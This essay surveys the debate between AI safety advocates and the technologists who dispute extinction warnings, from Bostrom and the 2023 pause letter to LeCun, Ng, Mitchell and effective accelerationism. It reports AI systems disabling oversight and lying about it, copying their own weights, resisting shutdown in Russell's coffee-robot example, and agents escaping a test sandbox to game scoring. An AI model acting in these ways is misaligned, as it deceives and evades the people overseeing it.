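# How Technologists Organised Against Warnings of AI Catastrophe

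## What warnings did the counter-movement respond to?

Since about 2022, a loose alliance of engineers, senior AI researchers, company founders and investors has organised against the claim that advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction, and against laws based on that claim. The alliance has no membership roll or agreed name, so "counter-movement" here refers to all of it. Some members believe on principle that AI development should go faster, but most object to the warnings for other reasons. Their common opponents are safety advocates, the people and groups who want AI development checked, regulated or slowed because of severe risks. The most serious of these is existential risk, the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control.

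The worry that AI could cause a catastrophe is about as old as computing. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised it, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert assessment written for governments and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. For decades it stayed mostly among academics and science fiction readers, but in the spring of 2023 it became a dispute about law and money.

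### How a system could escape control

Developers train a modern AI model by adjusting billions of numerical parameters (the weights) until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They cannot fully predict what it will do in new circumstances. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) loosely define alignment as the degree to which a system does what people want it to do, and warn that people disagree about what "we want" means. In one small experiment, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin in a game, with the coin always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned a goal that fitted every training example but that its makers had never intended.

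The existential-risk argument concerns a system that has the wrong goal and is far more capable than the people trying to correct it. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the argument what became its standard form. He takes intelligence to mean skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, including counting the grains of sand on a beach, because such skill does not determine the ends. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that very different goals call for many of the same intermediate steps. A system can do little for its goal once it is switched off, so it has a reason to keep running even if its makers gave it no interest in survival. It also has a reason to stop anyone from replacing its goal, because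 it would then do less for the present one.

Suppose engineers notice that a system is pursuing a goal they did not intend, and they try to correct it. The correction would get in the way of that goal. A weak system could do nothing about this, but a very capable one might, even without malice or consciousness, hide what it is doing, copy itself elsewhere, or gather resources until nobody could stop it. That would harm people who needed those resources or stood in the way.

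The argument is conditional, and much of the later dispute is about its conditions. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns what is possible, and he notes in a footnote that giving a superintelligent machine a chosen goal might be hard in practice. He also lists cases in which an agent would have reason to change its own goals, for instance to make its promises credible to others. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions that would all have to hold: systems capable enough to undermine control, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. Experts disagree about all three, and some think the scenario implausible.

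Researchers have seen fragments of such behaviour in laboratories. When experimenters told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some models disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, researchers gave a model what they presented as its own weights, and it copied them to a new server. As of February 2026, the Report judged that such behaviour remained rudimentary and that systems lacked the sustained autonomy needed to escape, though the relevant capabilities were improving.

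*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) graded 19 studies of eight properties that would matter if an AI system were to escape human control, including strategic deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication. Its overall verdict was "weakly plausible", a grade for the quality and direction of the evidence, not a probability. No study was sound enough to support a stronger finding that a dangerous property is present, in large part because results from artificial tests may not carry over to real use. The two available studies of autonomous replication pointed in opposite directions. All the systems studied date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the verdict does not cover newer ones. Three of the paper's six authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the best-known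 call for a pause, and the sample probably over-represents striking positive results. A bias towards alarm therefore does not easily explain so modest a verdict.

### The warnings, from 2014 to 2023

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to a general readership in 2014. It urged people to work out how to control a superintelligent machine before anyone builds one. Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, helped publicise the book. That August he speculated in a tweet that AI could be "potentially more dangerous than nukes", according to Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk*. He went further in October at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he called AI probably the "biggest existential threat" and compared building it to "summoning the demon", as Kedmey (2014) reported in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like ‘summoning the demon’*. He also asked for regulatory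 oversight at national and perhaps international level, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, whose advisory board he had joined.

The physicist Stephen Hawking followed in December. He predicted in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* that a full artificial intelligence would redesign itself at an ever faster rate, and that humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. He made no policy demand. The same article quoted Rollo Carpenter, creator of the chatbot Cleverbot, who expected people to stay in charge of the technology for "a decently long time". None of this started a political fight, because there was no product on the market yet.

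OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and its stronger successor, GPT-4, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, asked all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one quickly. Laboratories and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Press coverage focused on the pause, but the letter also proposed measures for legislators, which have lasted better: new regulators for AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, auditing and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research.

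Bengio and Musk signed, as did the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the economist Daron Acemoglu, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, and Emad Mostaque, whose company Stability AI published image-generating models. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March, and 27,565 by 5 May, but no major laboratory paused. A signature did not always mean full agreement. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the Future of Life Institute explained that its staff had written the text in consultation with Bengio, Russell and others, that the remaining signatories saw it only when asked to sign, and that somebody had maliciously added false names to the list. The institute also said it did not want to halt AI research in general.

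Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks laid much of the groundwork for systems like ChatGPT, left Google at the start of May 2023, aged 75. DW's *AI 'godfather' quits Google and voices fears about the field* (2023) quotes his tweet that he left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts Google", along with his praise for the company's conduct. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, he said his worry came partly from the way digital systems learn. Thousands of copies of one model can learn separately and instantly share what each has learned, which people cannot do. He also imagined a "bad actor" letting robots set their own sub-goals, which might come to include gaining more power, an example of instrumental convergence. Yet Hinton did not ask for a pause. He expected AI to do more good than harm in the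 short term and thought China would take the lead if American work stopped. He considered it the job of governments to ensure that developers thought about how to stop AI from "going rogue".

The last and shortest warning came on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It drew attention because of its signatories, listed in the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of three leading laboratories: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The statement called only for making the risk a priority, so people who disagreed about remedies could all sign it.

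Neither Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, nor Meta's leaders signed. LeCun had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Bengio. CIO Dive found nobody on the list from Amazon or from Hugging Face, whose website developers use to share AI models. LeCun and several other senior researchers thought the warnings were wrong.

### Who stood behind them, and which policies followed

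Academics gave the warnings authority and laboratory heads got them into the news, but much of the organisation and money came from elsewhere, especially from effective altruism (EA), a movement of people who try to do the most good they can with their money and careers. Many effective altruists also give great weight to the interests of future generations, so they regard extinction as the worst outcome because it would prevent all later lives. Many fund AI safety work or do it themselves. The largest funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker financed by the fortune of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who signed the May statement. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found both the Future of Life Institute and the Cambridge centre, and signed the pause letter.

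Opponents emphasised this money. Bristow and colleagues record the charge that a small, homogeneous and well-funded network had placed sympathetic people in influential positions, and they cite Politico's reports from October 2023 and February 2024 on billionaire-backed AI advisers and lobbyists in Washington. They also record the suspicion that talk of extinction benefits the laboratories by making their products sound powerful, attracting investment and encouraging rules that only large companies can afford to follow. This suspicion fits the May sentence better than the March letter. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei signed the sentence, which required nothing of them, but not the letter, whose main demand would have stopped work on their next models.

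Policy proposals came quickly, and most concerned frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A pause would stop developers from training new ones for a period. Licensing would require developers to get a government's permission first. Altman proposed licensing to a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before the one-sentence statement, suggesting an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable systems.

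A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a law applies to a model. The Future of Life Institute had defended the idea in its FAQs, arguing that most researchers considered total training computation a good proxy for how powerful a model would be. President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 used a threshold, requiring developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A regulator can apply a threshold before anyone has tested the model. But computation is an input, and it becomes a weaker proxy for a model's power as developers learn to get more capability out of the same amount.

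All of these proposals weighed heavily on developers who publish a model's trained parameters so that anyone can run or modify it, a practice known as open weights. Start-ups and university researchers build on such models because they cannot afford to train their own. Safety advocates see a particular difficulty with the practice. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) states that once a developer has released the weights, nobody can recall them, the risks spread across borders, and users can remove the built-in safeguards fairly easily. A company that runs its model on its own computers can cut off a dangerous customer, but a developer who has published the weights cannot. A law that held developers responsible for what others later did with a model would therefore burden those who published weights the most. This gave many engineers a reason to care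 about rules meant to prevent extinction, even if they had no opinion about that risk.

### Critics of present harms

Another group attacked the warnings but was not part of the counter-movement. Its members study the damage that AI already does, such as discrimination in hiring and policing, surveillance, and the mistreatment of workers. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, an influential 2021 paper on the harms of language models, is cited in the pause letter's first footnote, but the researchers who wrote the paper publicly rejected the letter within days. They and others objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from companies' present conduct.

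Bristow and colleagues trace much of this conflict to one factual disagreement. Safety advocates generally think that developers will eventually be able to build agents that nobody can control, while critics focused on present harms think the chance of this is negligible or zero for the foreseeable future. The two groups also differ in their values. Safety advocates tend to count everyone equally, including future people, while critics focused on present harms tend to prioritise people who are already the most burdened. Some of these critics also trace the fear of extinction to the ideology of a wealthy, mostly white and male elite.

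Critics of AI's present harms can sound like the counter-movement when they scorn "hype", and the counter-movement's members have borrowed their arguments, but the remedies differ completely. These critics distrust AI companies and generally want stronger rules on them, often the same audits and liability that safety advocates ask for. The critics and safety advocates also overlap more than their quarrel suggests. Bristow and colleagues call the division a caricature, since plenty of people hold views from both sides, and the Future of Life Institute replied to its critics that work on present and future harms was not mutually exclusive.

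### The episodes to come

- 2022: Effective accelerationism, a movement that treats faster technological progress as a moral duty, begins online.
- June 2023: The investor Marc Andreessen publishes *Why AI Will Save the World*.
- Autumn 2023: Researchers, open-source engineers and investors begin to sign the same letters.
- September 2024: California's governor vetoes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models.
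- January 2025: Donald Trump returns to the White House and revokes Biden's order on AI.
- September 2025: California enacts a narrower law, SB 53.
- 2026: AI industry money enters the US election campaigns.
- 2026: Calls for a slowdown return, and the counter-movement answers them.

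## Why did some senior AI researchers think the warnings were wrong?

Several of the people who rejected the warnings had helped build the field, and some had been arguing against them for years before ChatGPT. Their reasons differed. Some thought human-level AI was too far off to prepare for. Others expected it within decades but trusted engineers to make it safe, and a few thought AI would spread through society too slowly for anyone to lose control of it suddenly.

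### Overpopulation on Mars

In February 2015, a journalist asked Andrew Ng about Musk's and Hawking's fears about AI. Ng had helped launch Google Brain, Google's deep-learning research group, and was then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, he replied that he did not work on stopping AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. He said people might colonise Mars in hundreds of years and die there of pollution, but nobody could do productive work on the problem now. He made the same comparison at a San Francisco conference a year later, according to *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* (Higginbotham, 2016).

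Ng's joke reflected a technical judgement. He saw no path from the software he was shipping to software that could "turn evil", and he thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms". As evidence, he pointed to English-to-Chinese translation systems, which had processed nearly all the parallel text that exists in the two languages, more than anyone could read in a lifetime, and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that people must learn in a very different way. In *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, a written answer from his Baidu years, he also complained that policymakers were already misallocating resources to "a phantom", when the problem AI would most obviously cause was the loss of jobs.

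A commenter in the 2015 discussion thread *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") pointed out that Ng's example, overcrowding on Mars, would be absurd to work on because several other things would have to happen first. Nobody is trying to overcrowd Mars, but Ng's employer and its rivals were spending heavily to make machines more intelligent. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell instead compared the situation to a plan to move the whole human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe, drink or eat there.

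Ng's argument about productivity was stronger. Researchers in 2015 had no example of the kind of system Bostrom described, so they risked solving the wrong problem. But some useful work was possible soon afterwards. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of them concerned with safety, published a way to train a system from people's judgements of its behaviour, and developers later used versions of it to make chatbots follow instructions. Researchers don't yet know whether the method would still work on a system that understood more than the people judging it.

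### What the fellows answered in 2016

Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, argued that the popular fear of AI "equates intelligence with autonomy". Marginal Revolution's *What Do AI Researchers Think of the Risks of AI?* (2015) quotes the passage. A program can be very good at answering questions and still do nothing until somebody asks one. In 2016 Etzioni tried to bring data to the dispute, turning from whether the danger was real to how far away it was.

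In March of that year the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) sent a one-question survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, researchers honoured for long and significant contributions. The question gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when the fellows thought "we" would achieve it. Eighty (41%) answered. The percentages below come from AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*, and the head counts are calculated from them.

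| Answer | Share | Fellows |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, under a subtitle claiming that few of "the people who should really know" believed AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by his definition 92.5% of the respondents saw no foreseeable threat.

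Within weeks, Allan Dafoe, then a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied to Etzioni in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that his survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell had answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted this as evidence that Russell was not worried. By the same logic, they wrote, people should ignore climate change. They added that the headline could just as well have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

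They also had a survey that did cover danger. Bostrom had questioned the 100 most cited AI researchers, and more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15% chance that human-level machine intelligence would be, on balance, bad or extremely bad for humanity. That survey had a weakness too, since only 31% of the people contacted across all its groups responded, and people who worry about a subject may be more likely to respond.

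Dafoe and Russell answered the argument that the danger was distant by recalling the physicist Ernest Rutherford, who on 11 September 1933 dismissed the extraction of energy from atoms as "moonshine". Less than 24 hours later, Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows why "not for 25 years" is a poor reason to stop thinking about something irreversible, but it doesn't prove that experts usually expect technologies to arrive later than they do. For decades, physicists have also predicted fusion power too early.

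Etzioni responded on 2 November 2016. He apologised for quoting an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, but defended his article for adding data to a debate that needed it. He was partly right, because his poll is decent evidence that few leading researchers in 2016 expected superintelligence soon, which some press coverage had obscured. But the poll did not measure how many of them feared it, which later surveys asked experts directly.

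### Yann LeCun's engineering case

LeCun's argument is the most complete of the group, and he concedes more than Ng does, accepting that machines will one day surpass people. According to a summary in the same 2015 thread, he agreed with Musk that important issues would arise once human-level AI came near, but wanted people to discuss them and not yet act. He gave his full argument in an interview with The Hub, a Canadian publication, before a public debate in Toronto in June 2023. He was then at Meta, which had a commercial interest in open AI research, but his arguments can be judged on their merits.

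He first argued that people form hierarchies and seek dominance because they evolved as a social species, like baboons and chimpanzees. Orangutans, he said, do not want to dominate anybody, and even among people, the cleverest are not generally the ones who want to lead. He concluded that intelligence does not bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers can build machines that lack this desire and are "subservient to us".

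This argument rebuts the film version of the danger, in which a clever machine comes to resent its owners, but it is weaker against Bostrom's version, in which the harm comes from a machine pursuing an ordinary goal. Yoshua Bengio, interviewed for the same series, gave an account similar to Bostrom's, in which a system might please or fool people in order to keep running.

Russell had made this point to LeCun in a 2019 Facebook exchange, using the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 for delivering the coffee, and there is a probability p that somebody will switch it off on the way. If the robot leaves that person alone, its expected reward is 1 − p. If it can first disable the person without losing any reward, its expected reward is 1. Disabling the person is therefore the better plan for any p above zero, even if the robot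 has no fear or ambition.

LeCun answered that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. In the example, the engineer adds a penalty c for harming people, so that disabling the person yields 1 − c, and the robot leaves the person alone whenever c is larger than p. But the penalty covers only the interference the engineer thought of. Locking the kitchen door so that nobody can reach the switch may harm no one, and the robot still gains by doing it if that reduces its reward by less than p. The argument then shifts from animal instincts to whether designers can write down everything that matters.

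LeCun thinks they can do it well enough. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* sketched a system that uses an internal model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, then chooses the sequence that best meets its objectives. Engineers would hard-wire some of those objectives, and learning could not change them. He told The Hub that he had a potential solution to the safety problem, "which we haven't built. So we don't know if it works".

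Bengio replied that a mismatch between what people intend and what they specify is normal, citing economics and more than a decade of work on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. The agent that ran to the old place instead of the coin is a small example. Russell has explained why the mismatch matters more as systems grow more capable. If an objective includes some of the things people care about and omits others, a powerful optimiser will often push the omitted ones to extremes because doing so gains a little on the included ones. LeCun's hard-wired costs might limit this, but he has not demonstrated that his design would hold in a system more capable than its designers.

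He relies more on an argument about how engineers work. In a talk reported by Fortune (2023), he said that asking how to make human-level AI safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe, before anyone had invented one. Turbojets later became extremely reliable through enormous effort. He expected human-level AI to develop gradually too. Engineers would first build systems much less intelligent than people, run them in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment), switch them off when necessary and improve them by degrees. If a machine could not be made safe, he said, "we're just not going to build it". As a precedent, he cited the nuclear-powered cars and rockets that engineers seriously considered in the 1950s and gave up as too dangerous.

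Aircraft are a fair model for much of AI, but they became safe partly through crashes. After two de Havilland Comet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage and identified metal fatigue, and engineers changed how they design aircraft. Learning this way requires that people survive to investigate. Dafoe and Russell had argued that the danger of advanced AI lay in the "potential irreversibility" of deploying an optimiser more intelligent than the people who set its objectives, and engineers cannot correct an irreversible mistake by iterating. LeCun would answer that engineers will learn enough from small failures to avoid the large one. Nobody can know that in advance, and it is less likely if a system behaves well in tests because it can recognise them.

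Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had helped lead the call for a pause, doubted that companies would hold back. He told The Hub that researchers had advised for years against connecting powerful systems to the internet or teaching them to write code, and that commercial pressure had already led companies to do both. He compared them with drug makers, which had also asked the public to trust them until harmful medicines led governments to demand proof of safety before sale. The comparison suggests that regulation can help a dangerous technology thrive, but it undermines the idea that customers' dislike of unsafe products is protection enough.

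LeCun also answered people who feared criminals more than runaway machines. He argued that well-meaning people are more numerous and better funded, so they will have more powerful AI. Social networks, for instance, already use AI to remove terrorist propaganda. They can do this because they own the platform and can delete the posts, but a defence against an engineered disease may take months to make and distribute after the attack has begun, however good the defender's AI is.

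The last part of LeCun's case, which he made in talks that year, was a mathematical reason to distrust the way chatbots produce answers. Systems like ChatGPT are autoregressive, meaning they write in small pieces of text called tokens and choose each one based on those before it. If each token has a small independent chance e of being an error from which the answer cannot recover, an answer of n tokens avoids such errors with probability (1 − e)^n, which shrinks exponentially as n grows. With e at 1%, an answer of 500 tokens has less than a 1% chance of being right. The weak point is the assumption that errors are independent and permanent, since a model that can check its work and go back has a way to recover.

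LeCun told The Hub that current AI systems were "intrinsically unsafe", as his opponents argued, and would remain so if scaling them up somehow produced human-level intelligence. He was calm because he thought scaling would not produce it, and because he expected developers to abandon these systems for ones that were easier to control and could reason and plan. He bet that this would happen within five years. Bengio also thought that current systems lacked some ingredients, but large numbers of researchers were looking for them, and he could not say whether finding them would take a few years or decades. He thought that uncertainty was itself a reason to start work.

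### Melanie Mitchell and the Munk Debate

On 22 June 2023, LeCun and Melanie Mitchell, who studies AI and complex systems at the Santa Fe Institute, argued against the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at the Munk Debates in Toronto. Bengio and Tegmark argued for it. Mitchell had already opposed Russell on a similar motion on the organisers' podcast, according to *Stuart Russell on The Munk Debates* (2021), a notice from CHAI, Russell's research centre at Berkeley.

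Her position differed from LeCun's. She doubted that AI would become capable and autonomous enough to replace people in the near future. She told The Hub that much of what people know about the world comes from having bodies and acting on things from infancy, while language models learn only from text. She said the models had no desires or agency, and that people projected both onto them because they were fluent. Her example was a widely repeated story that GPT-4 had hired a worker online to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots, and lied to the worker. But GPT-4 could not access the web, and a human tester had typed everything in and suggested the hiring service.

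Mitchell was right about who carried out the actions, which the press accounts had left out. But according to OpenAI's own description of the test, GPT-4 composed the lie, a claim to have poor eyesight, after reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot. The system's main limitation in 2023 was its lack of access to tools, which developers could add.

On stage she also argued that a truly intelligent system would understand what people meant by an instruction and would not carry it out in an absurdly literal way. Modern chatbots support her point about understanding, since they interpret vague requests well. The standard reply, from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, is that a system can understand a goal without sharing it, just as people know why evolution gave them a sex drive and still use contraception.

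She also argued from her own discipline that complex systems can be fragile but are also resilient, and that an attacker or a rogue system would have to get through many layers of institutions and technology to end civilisation. She saw misuse by people as the only plausible catastrophic scenario and doubted that AI would add a uniquely powerful means of destruction. Bengio and Tegmark needed to show only that the chance of these layers failing was too large to ignore. But their estimates of that chance had little empirical basis, and Bristow and colleagues record that critics had already accused safety advocates of assigning probabilities to catastrophe without evidence.

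Mitchell also said she was "very optimistic" about governments' efforts to regulate AI. An audience member could vote with her and still want stricter rules for the industry, so the debate's result is a poor measure of support for the counter-movement.

Before the debate, 67% of the audience supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a three-point swing to LeCun and Mitchell, who won under the rules although about 64% of the final votes still supported the motion. A few days later, Munk Debates (2023) announced that only 3% of the audience had changed their opinions, but a net swing does not show how many people switched. If 9% of each camp had switched, the swing would have been the same, because more people had supported the motion to begin with. The voting system also failed, and the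 organisers collected the final votes by email, so the people who voted before and after the debate may not be the same. The debate is therefore weak evidence that either side persuaded anybody.

### A slower world

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who formerly directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, was dismissive of both the hopes and the fears about AI. In *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017), he listed mistakes people make when predicting the future of AI. One is to mistake performance for competence. A person who can caption a photograph of people playing frisbee in a park can also say how far a frisbee flies or whether a person can eat one, so observers wrongly assume that a program that writes the caption knows these things too. Another is to imagine a future technology so powerful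 that nobody can say what its limits are. Predictions about it then become a matter of faith, because no evidence could count against them.

Brooks's third complaint, which bears directly on extinction, is that films put one superintelligent machine into an otherwise unchanged world. He argued that people would live with many less capable machines first, and would adapt to them and alter them along the way. This resembles LeCun's faith in iteration, but relies on society as a whole and not only on engineers. It has the same gap, because a world with many capable machines has had practice with earlier ones but also depends more on machines. Brooks's charge that the warnings cannot be tested has lost some force since 2017, because researchers now run experiments on deception and resistance to shutdown, though these are still artificial.

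Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the idea of a slow transition into a full theory in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can stay in control of and should not treat as a new species. They also count electricity and the internet as normal, so the word does not mean unimportant. AI methods can improve quickly, but companies must then build useful products, and people and institutions must change how they work before they can adopt them. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and routines around them. Adoption is even slower in fields where errors can kill, such as medicine.

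Narayanan and Kapoor answer the fear of losing control by separating intelligence from power, meaning the ability to change one's surroundings. They argue that people decide what even a very intelligent system can access, and can restrict its permissions, monitor it, audit it and fit automatic cut-offs, as they do with dangerous machinery and untrusted staff. An AI that followed orders so literally that it would kill people to carry them out would fail at minor jobs long before anyone gave it major ones. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe in isolation. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot detect whether the email is for marketing or fraud, so better defences lie downstream, such as in email filters. They conclude that governments should invest in resilience and be wary of laws that keep powerful models in few hands.

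Safety advocates can accept nearly all of this about hospitals and factories and still object. The organisations that make AI adopt it fastest, and the delays that protect a hospital hardly apply to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 of early signs that AI systems were helping researchers build their successors, according to The Indian Express' *The AI safety debate*. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can keep power from an AI system, but someone has to apply their controls, and safety advocates warn that competing companies will hand over that power instead.

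### The predictions by late 2026

None of Etzioni's 80 fellows expected superintelligence within ten years, and they were right. When that period ended in March 2026, nobody had built a system that met Bostrom's definition. The six who chose 10 to 25 years have until 2041, and the predictions of the much larger group who chose a later date cannot yet be tested.

Ng was right that translation needed a different design, which came two years later, in 2017, with the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models. But the gap he had read as a sign that AI had a long way to go closed within a few years. He has also shortened his own estimate a great deal. In 2015 he spoke of dangerous AI as hundreds or perhaps thousands of years away, while QOSHE's *Andrew Ng Says AGI Is Decades Away* (2026) gives his estimate for AGI, artificial general intelligence that matches people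 at all kinds of tasks, as decades. The two estimates are not directly comparable, because dangerous AI and AGI are not quite the same thing.

LeCun's bet runs until June 2028, and it looks poor. In July 2025 Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that an experimental language model had solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, writing its proofs in ordinary language. Developers had achieved the reasoning LeCun wanted with autoregressive models, the kind of system he expected to disappear, by training them to write long intermediate workings in which they could catch some of their own errors. He can still argue that doing mathematics in text is far from understanding the physical world. He left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds the alternative, and Alliancy, a French magazine, reported in September 2026 that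 he still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

Brooks began publishing dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. He predicted that the field would agree on a "next big thing" after deep learning between 2023 and 2027, and in 2024 he counted this as correct because of ChatGPT and similar systems. That was generous, because those systems are deep learning. He does not expect a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. His scepticism has held up better in robotics than in language.

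Narayanan and Kapoor forecast that AI would not clearly outperform trained people at predicting geopolitical events, or at persuading others to act against their own interests. Within weeks, Schoenegger and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (2025) that a language model was better than people working for bonuses at persuading quiz-takers to choose particular answers, including wrong ones that cost them money. The human persuaders were not specialists, but the result was early evidence against the forecast.

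The severest test of these views was an accident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents undergoing a cybersecurity test got round their safeguards and attacked Hugging Face. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and judged in August that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored. That fits Russell's coffee robot far better than a baboon, since the agents did harm as a means to an ordinary end. The accident also weakens three reassurances. Etzioni distinguished intelligence from autonomy, but developers had supplied the autonomy. LeCun trusted sandboxes, but this one did not contain the agents. Slow adoption was supposed to limit the danger, but the failure happened during testing, before any customer was involved.

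The sceptics can point out that people found the agents and stopped them, and that OpenAI tightened its controls and paused its largest planned training run, roughly as LeCun said engineers would. The agents were also the type of system he had called unsafe. Nothing that happened came close to threatening humanity, and OpenAI would have prevented much of the damage if it had enforced strict limits on what a system can reach, one of the rules on Narayanan and Kapoor's list.

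Asianet Newsable's *Google Brain Co-founder Calls AI Extinction Warnings ‘More Science Fiction Than Science’* quotes Andrew Ng from a television interview in September 2026, when laboratory heads were calling for a slower pace. He was "quite dismayed" by the new warnings and suspected that companies were using them for publicity and to influence regulation. He accepted that AI brought real risks, including to cybersecurity, and wanted better testing and safeguards for what he called "practical engineering problems".

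## What is effective accelerationism, and how did it spread?

Ng, LeCun and Mitchell disputed how dangerous AI would become. The founders of effective accelerationism (e/acc, pronounced "ee-ack") went further and argued that people have a moral duty to speed up technology, AI above all. Only a small part of the counter-movement accepts the whole doctrine, but e/acc gave the alliance much of its slang and a label that engineers could add to their online profiles.

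### Four pseudonyms on Twitter

The earliest known e/acc text is a May 2022 newsletter by four people using their Twitter names: @BasedBeffJezos (a play on the name of Amazon's founder), @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. In a tweet that month, quoted in The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Jezos presented e/acc as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted that the announcement was partly a "shitpost", a deliberately silly message. But according to the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose, in *The Automation Race*, the founders promised in their manifesto to "usher in the next evolution of consciousness, creating unthinkable next-generation lifeforms".

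In a live audio discussion on Twitter with the investor Marc Andreessen in March 2023, Jezos and bayeslord described how effective accelerationism began. This account relies on a listener's rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), so the wording is approximate. Jezos and bayeslord had met in similar audio rooms, where five to twenty people talked about physics and the meaning of life at three or four in the morning. Jezos, who had trained as a physicist, said he had once fallen into nihilism because the universe will eventually run out of usable energy, and that thinking about why life arose had pulled him out of it. He also said he had gifted friends who had become depressed about the future after reading too much about AI catastrophe.

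The group bonded over scorn for effective altruists and AI safety researchers, whom Jezos called hall monitors. Zestular came up with the name to mock effective altruism, but it also reflected a different view of how to do good. Mother Jones quotes Jezos advising people to invest in inspiring start-ups instead of giving money away.

bayeslord had a more specific fear. In 2019 Bostrom had published *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, which considers the possibility that some future invention will let a few people destroy civilisation. Bostrom argued that a world like that could stabilise itself only through very intensive policing and strong global governance. He did not claim to know that we live in one. bayeslord read the paper as a plan for a worldwide surveillance state, and he thought the plan had become plausible once Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and effective altruist,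 began spending heavily on US politics. Bankman-Fried's company collapsed in November 2022, which the founders took as proof that effective altruists could not plan as well as they claimed.

### From molecules to markets

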